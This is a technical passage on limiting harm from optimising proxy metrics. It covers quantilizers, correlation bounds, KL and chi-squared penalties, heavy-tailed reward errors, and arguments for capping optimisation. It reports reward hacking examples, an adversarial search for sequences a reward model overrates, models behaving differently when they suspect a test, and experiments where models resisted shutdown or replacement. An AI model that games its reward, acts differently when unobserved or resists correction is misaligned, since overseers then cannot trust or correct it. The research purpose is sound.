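These results are mathematical, with small worked examples and no tests on real AI systems. A language model may not consistently maximise anything when it chooses its actions, and a more erratic system would be harder to predict than the limits suggest. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on how a model chooses its actions. If a model suspected it was being tested in every observed run, those runs put no limit on what it would do when it didn't suspect a test, unless evaluators assume something about how the two situations are related.

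## Limiting the harm from optimising a proxy

When nobody can predict what a system will do in new conditions, developers can keep it close to behaviour they already trust. Staying closer limits the harm a faulty metric can do, but also limits how much the system can improve. Several results make this trade-off exact, and they still hold as training raises the metric.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

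In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, one of the simplest methods. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the answers of a model trained to imitate people. It ranks the actions by the metric, discards all but the top fraction *q*, and picks at random from the rest. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer could draft 1,000 answers and give the user one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

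Each surviving action becomes 1/*q* times as probable as before, and no action gains more than that. If *p(x)* is the trusted probability of action *x*, and *c(x)* is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]=\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top }q}\frac{p(x)}{q}\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c].$$

If the trusted answers do $0.02 of harm on average, answers from the top 1% do at most $2 of harm on average. They do that much only if every harmful answer is in the top 1%.

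Nobody needs to know which answers are harmful or why the metric misjudges them, but the trusted distribution must already be very safe. If it leads to disaster once in a million actions, setting *q* = 0.01 could raise that rate to once in 10,000. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one disaster would then rise from 1% to as much as 63%.

Picking the best of 100 answers has the same bound, because it never makes an answer more than 100 times as probable. A system that searches every possible answer for the highest score has no bound. The bound can also fail on long tasks. If a system quantilizes each of ten successive decisions with *q* = 0.5, it can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as probable. Ranking whole plans and quantilizing once is safer.

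### What a correlation guarantees

The quantilizer's bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit. Guaranteeing a benefit requires assuming that the metric contains information about the target. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the two have a correlation *r* over the states and actions that a base policy visits.

Rescale the metric and the target so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results *m* and *g*. Let *w* be the number of times more often the new policy visits a given state and action than the base policy does. The gain in the target, in standard deviations, is then

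$$\Delta_G=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w\,g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(w,g).$$

The target rises if the behaviour that becomes more common tends to be good. The gain in the metric, Δ<sub>M</sub>, is the covariance of *w* with *m*. The variance of *w* is the chi-squared divergence *D* between the two policies' visits.

Now split the target into a part that the metric explains and a remainder *u*, which has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with *m*:

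$$g=r\,m+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_G=r\,\Delta_M+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(w,u).$$

Only the last covariance is unknown. Since *m* and *u* are uncorrelated, the squares of their covariances with *w* cannot add up to more than the variance of *w*. The unknown covariance is therefore at worst −√(*D* − Δ<sub>M</sub>²), which gives

$$\Delta_G\;\ge\;r\,\Delta_M-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-\Delta_M^2}.$$

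This is the bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier split the metric instead of the target, and obtained

$$\Delta_G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_M-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right).$$

Both bounds are above zero under the same condition:

$$\Delta_M^2 > (1-r^2)\,D.$$

Suppose *r* = 0.9 and training raises the metric by one standard deviation. This requires a divergence of at least 1, and the guarantee disappears when the divergence reaches 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

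| Divergence *D* | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu, Sun and Zheng |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.42 | −0.41 |

The newer bound matters most for policies that raise the metric with little unnecessary change in behaviour. It doesn't extend the range in which improvement is certain.

That range shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. A policy can use 5.3 times the minimum divergence needed for its metric gain at *r* = 0.9, but only 1.3 times at *r* = 0.5.

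The same formulas apply to quantilizers, which have a divergence of 1/*q* − 1. If the metric is normally distributed and *r* = 0.9, choosing from the top 4% is guaranteed to beat the trusted distribution. Choosing from the top 1% could make the target 1.8 standard deviations worse than under the trusted distribution, though it would be 2.4 standard deviations better if target and metric were jointly normal. Most of that difference comes from not knowing how the metric's errors depend on the target.

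The bound doesn't always provide a useful guarantee. For every value of *r*, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which some policy improves both the metric and the target but no policy makes the bound positive. A developer who maximises the bound in such a case keeps the base policy, for which the bound is zero.

### Testing the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method by subtracting a penalty proportional to √*D* from the metric. Since *w* is too hard to calculate exactly, they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate *w*.

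They tested the method in four simulated worlds and on a small chat model:

- Traffic: this is the simulator with the blocked on-ramps, where the metric is average speed and the target is short commutes.
- Pandemic: the policy sets lockdown rules, and the metric leaves out their political cost.
- Glucose: the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The target is the patient's health, but the metric puts the cost of insulin first.
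- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants, and the metric adds a reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered.
- Chat: a reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the metric, and one with 8 billion stands in for the target.

The table gives the median target score over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Metric alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on the target |
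|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Policies trained on the metric alone did worse than the base policy in all five cases. Adding the chi-squared penalty made them do better than the base policy in every case. With the penalty, they achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the target itself in traffic and glucose, but only about 11% in the pandemic.

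The usual KL penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions one decision at a time, did not help with glucose. Small changes in each decision can add up to a very different result. Suppose a base policy has a one in 10,000 chance at each step of taking an irreversible action, and training raises this to one in 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.0014 nats per decision, but over 1,000 steps the chance of taking the action at least once rises from about 10% to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty of this general kind on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. Comparing how often the policies visit each state measures the accumulated change.

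For a chat model that gives a single answer, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visits, but the choice between KL and chi-squared still matters. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as common, KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. When another model compared the trained chat models with the base model, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. But one of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, whereas every chi-squared run won at least 52%.

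These scores overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty strengths and reported the one with the best target score. A developer who can't measure the target couldn't choose the strength this way.

Liu, Sun and Zheng instead used a method that finds the worst target that would still have a correlation of *r* with the metric, and trains the policy to do as well as possible on it. They also trained the network that estimates *w* for much longer. The worst-case figures below are in standard deviations of the target, relative to the base policy, and exclude states that the base policy never visits.

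| Environment | Assumed *r* | Worst case, Laidlaw's method | Worst case, robust method | Actual target score, base policy | Actual target score, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.0 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 5.96 | 8.24 |
| Chat | 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 | 15.97 | 16.32 |

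Every worst-case figure is negative, so neither method guaranteed an improvement in any environment. But the robust method improved the actual target in all five. Laidlaw's method scored higher than the robust method on the actual target in the traffic, tomato and chat environments, but scored below the base policy in the pandemic environment.

The traffic result shows that the divergence can far exceed the limit for a guaranteed improvement. The robust policy raised the metric by 3.6 standard deviations, which guarantees an improvement only while the divergence is below about 14.5. By the formula above, a worst case of −268 implies a divergence of about 80,000. The chat model's divergence was about 0.93, slightly above its limit of 0.84.

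Knowing more about the target can make the guarantee positive. In a variant of the method, Liu, Sun and Zheng assumed that the target was a weighted sum of features already in the metric, such as speed and acceleration. The worst case then improved to +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. But the assumption ruled out any features that the metric had omitted, and the actual target included some of these. When they recalculated the worst case with the actual target's features, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

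### Where the correlation comes from

The main objection to these bounds is that *r* is a correlation with the hidden target, so developers must either assume it or estimate it from gold labels.

Because *r* concerns only the base policy, people using the chi-squared bound can label that policy's outputs once. Later they need to measure only the metric and the divergence, neither of which requires gold labels. In the earlier example of a judge model, by contrast, people had to check new answers each time the system changed.

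Suppose people label 100 of the base policy's outputs and find a correlation of 0.9. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.93. For a metric gain of one standard deviation, the guarantee could end at a divergence anywhere between 3.7 and 7.6, so a cautious developer would use 3.7.

For a learned reward model, prediction error can also give a lower bound on *r*. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if the average squared error under the base policy is at most *ε* times the target's variance, then *r* is at least 1 − *ε*. An error of 10% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. But measuring that error requires gold labels too.

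Rare disasters can make any such estimate badly wrong. If one output in 100,000 is 300 standard deviations worse than usual but gets an ordinary score from the metric, even a sample of 1,000 labelled outputs would miss it 99% of the time and could show a correlation of 0.9. Such outputs nearly double the target's variance, so the true correlation would be about 0.65. The guarantee for a one-standard-deviation gain would then hold only up to a divergence of about 1.7, not 5.3. The labels may also be imperfect, in which case the estimate is of the metric's correlation with the checkers' opinions, not with the target.

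Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values of the assumed correlation *r* and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case, but this provides little evidence about the true correlation. The worst case of their traffic policy changes from −2,795 to −22 when only the assumed *r* is changed from 0.1 to 0.9. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose *r* when it is unknown, and suggest estimating it from labels or training for good performance across a range of values.

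The divergence is also only an estimate. If the second network underestimates how unusual some behaviour is, training can lead the policy to exploit the mistake. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained with Laidlaw's original settings did visit states that the base policy hadn't, partly because the network had too little training. Training the network more reduced these visits. But their theoretical bound on the estimate's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

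### When a KL penalty fails

Most developers of chat models use a KL penalty to stop the policy from moving too far. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. (Thomas Kwa is also the first author of METR's paper on time horizons.)

Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error, and the chance that the error exceeds *t* is *t*<sup>−3</sup>. A policy behaves as before 99% of the time, but in the other 1% it gives answers with errors above 1,000. This raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gives answers with errors above one million, but only once in 100,000 times, the average score still rises by about 15, while the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. By choosing ever more extreme answers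 ever more rarely, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence, even though hardly any of its answers have improved.

Light tails prevent this. If the chance of an error above *t* is *e*<sup>−t</sup>, extreme errors are so rare that choosing answers with them even occasionally requires a large KL divergence from the original policy. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases has a divergence of at least about 10 nats, and this minimum stays about the same if the errors are made larger and proportionally rarer.

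A chi-squared penalty would heavily penalise the policies in the first example, which have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. But it doesn't work for all heavy-tailed errors. If the chance of an error above *t* were *t*<sup>−1.5</sup>, the metric's variance would be infinite, and the same trick would also shrink the chi-squared divergence towards zero. The correlation bound would not apply, because *r* would be undefined.

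Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The score distributions mostly looked like bell curves. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

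Sampling rarely finds the most extreme inputs, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output, but the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average score. None of the sequences the search found would therefore let a policy raise its average score substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

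This is reasonable evidence that the two models lacked heavy tails when Kwa and colleagues tested them, though a stronger search might have found higher scores. It isn't evidence that a KL penalty makes them safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the target without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded target, but they doubt that errors in real reward models are independent. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a Starling reward model of the same size picked worse programs than random choice would have.

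The policies in Kwa and colleagues' proof are also only one way to get a high score, and training may not produce them. Developers can rule them out by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new proxy gap. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### The covariance between metric and target

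Dependence between the error and the target can hurt a policy even when tails are light. An exact formula shows when this happens. The policy that best trades off the metric against a KL penalty multiplies the base probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*tM*</sup> and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number *t* grows as the penalty weakens. Differentiating the average target gives

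$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[G]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(M,G),$$

where both sides are calculated under the current policy. The target stops rising exactly when its covariance with the metric reaches zero.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are dull, 39.9% are good and 0.1% are manipulative. The metric scores them 0, 1 and 3, but their true values are 0, 1 and −10.

| *t* | Manipulative answers | Covariance of metric and target | Average target |
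|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | +0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 10.2% | −2.03 | −0.27 |

No tail is involved, since there are only three possible scores. The trouble is that the highest score belongs to the worst answers.

The formula also gives the reward lost by optimising the proxy. Let *w*<sub>M</sub> be the factor by which optimising the metric changes each answer's probability, and *w*<sub>G</sub> the factor if someone could optimise the target with the same KL penalty. The difference between the resulting average targets is

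$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(G,\;w_G-w_M).$$

At *t* = 0.9, the policy trained on the target would average 0.62, about 0.10 more than the policy trained on the proxy. At *t* = 2, the difference is about 1.1.

A developer with gold labels for current outputs could stop training when the covariance reaches zero. But real training doesn't follow this ideal path exactly, which helps explain why the correlation that Sahoo and Shenk tracked was a poor warning.

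### Behaviour the base policy never shows

None of the bounds based on a trusted distribution cover states that the base policy never visits. The proxy's correlation with the target under that policy contains no information about those states, so the target there could be arbitrarily bad. This impossibility result assumes there is no limit to how bad the target can get.

With such a limit, the extra loss is at most the share of time spent in unvisited states multiplied by the worst possible value. In the tomato world, the robust policy spent about 1/100,000 of its time in states that the base policy hadn't visited in 1,000 sampled runs. Those states would lower the guarantee by only 0.01 if the worst of them were 1,000 standard deviations below average, but by 10 if it were a million below.

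Language models give every possible sequence of tokens some probability, but in practice this does little to avoid the problem. The chat model's probability for the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found was about one in 10<sup>582</sup>. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a chi-squared divergence of around 10<sup>578</sup>, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

### The case for limiting optimisation in general

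*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

The argument starts with the premise that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the training data are finite, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best solution. This is true, but it doesn't show that the result is dangerous. One of these errors, stopping early, is also a proposed remedy.

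The claim that the objective itself will be wrong is well supported. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and are sometimes inconsistent, so nobody can write them down completely.

The weakest premise is that this mismatch will probably cause a strong Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation lowers the target. Maier and colleagues rely on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results about tails, and reason that an AI system's errors can grow along the many dimensions that its objective leaves out. But not knowing the tail's shape doesn't show that it is heavy, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured mostly looked light-tailed. Even heavy tails can't make selection worse than random choice unless the errors depend on the target. They often do, as the tests on code showed, but each metric needs its own check. The mathematics also treats training as picking the best from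 a fixed distribution of models, which leaves out much of what happens in training.

Maier and colleagues then argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. But developers can notice results getting worse without a formula for the goal, by checking samples as they train. If they can bound the angle between metric and target, they can also use Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule to avoid a decline. These methods fail if the decline is sudden, or if developers can't undo the damage by the time they see it.

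The conclusion therefore depends on the last premise, that capable agents will tend to resist correction because almost any goal is easier to achieve without interference. If that is right, passing the turning point in order to find it could be irreversible. Maier and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models tried to avoid being shut down or replaced, but acknowledge that some philosophers dispute the general claim. The experiments show that current models can behave this way, but they don't show that further optimisation will inevitably make them do so.

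Maier and colleagues propose stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's size. But if the argument is right that the turning point can't be located, nobody can tell whether a given limit comes before it. Limiting distance from a trusted policy partly avoids this problem, because the quantilizer's bound requires an estimate of how much harm the trusted policy does, but not of where the metric fails.

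### Objectives that judge only outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues derive a different kind of limit, based on how much information a safe objective must contain. Their bound on the number of bits showed that this amount can be enormous. For limiting harm, it matters which systems the theorem covers.

It concerns *consequentialist* objectives, which judge an agent only by the outcome. It does not cover objectives that judge the actions themselves, such as imitating what people do. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment well and chooses the best policy for its objective. Random behaviour is safe in the paper's model. An untrained coding agent at an electricity company would probably never write a change that anyone accepted, but a very capable one that maximised the wrong measure of reliability could do great damage to the grid.

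The theorem also requires the objective to stay fixed. In the formal model, the objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences contain. Developers who change the objective after seeing what an agent does add such information, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the whole process. It still applies to the final objective if they stop changing it and the agent then becomes much more capable.

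The remedy that Marklund and colleagues examine most closely is limiting the agent's capability. They prove that an agent can still be useful when its optimisation is limited, so an imperfect objective does not make every useful agent catastrophic.

A quantilizer is one way to apply such a constraint. It doesn't maximise its objective, and if its trusted distribution comes from human behaviour, that distribution already contains a great deal of information about what people want, which nobody had to put into the objective. But the quantilizer then can't do much that people wouldn't do anyway. Marklund and colleagues note that judging outcomes is appealing because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. If a trusted distribution of research plans contained a cure only once in a billion plans, a quantilizer would need *q* to be about one in a billion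 to have a good chance of choosing it. Its guarantee would then allow up to a billion times the harm of an ordinary plan.
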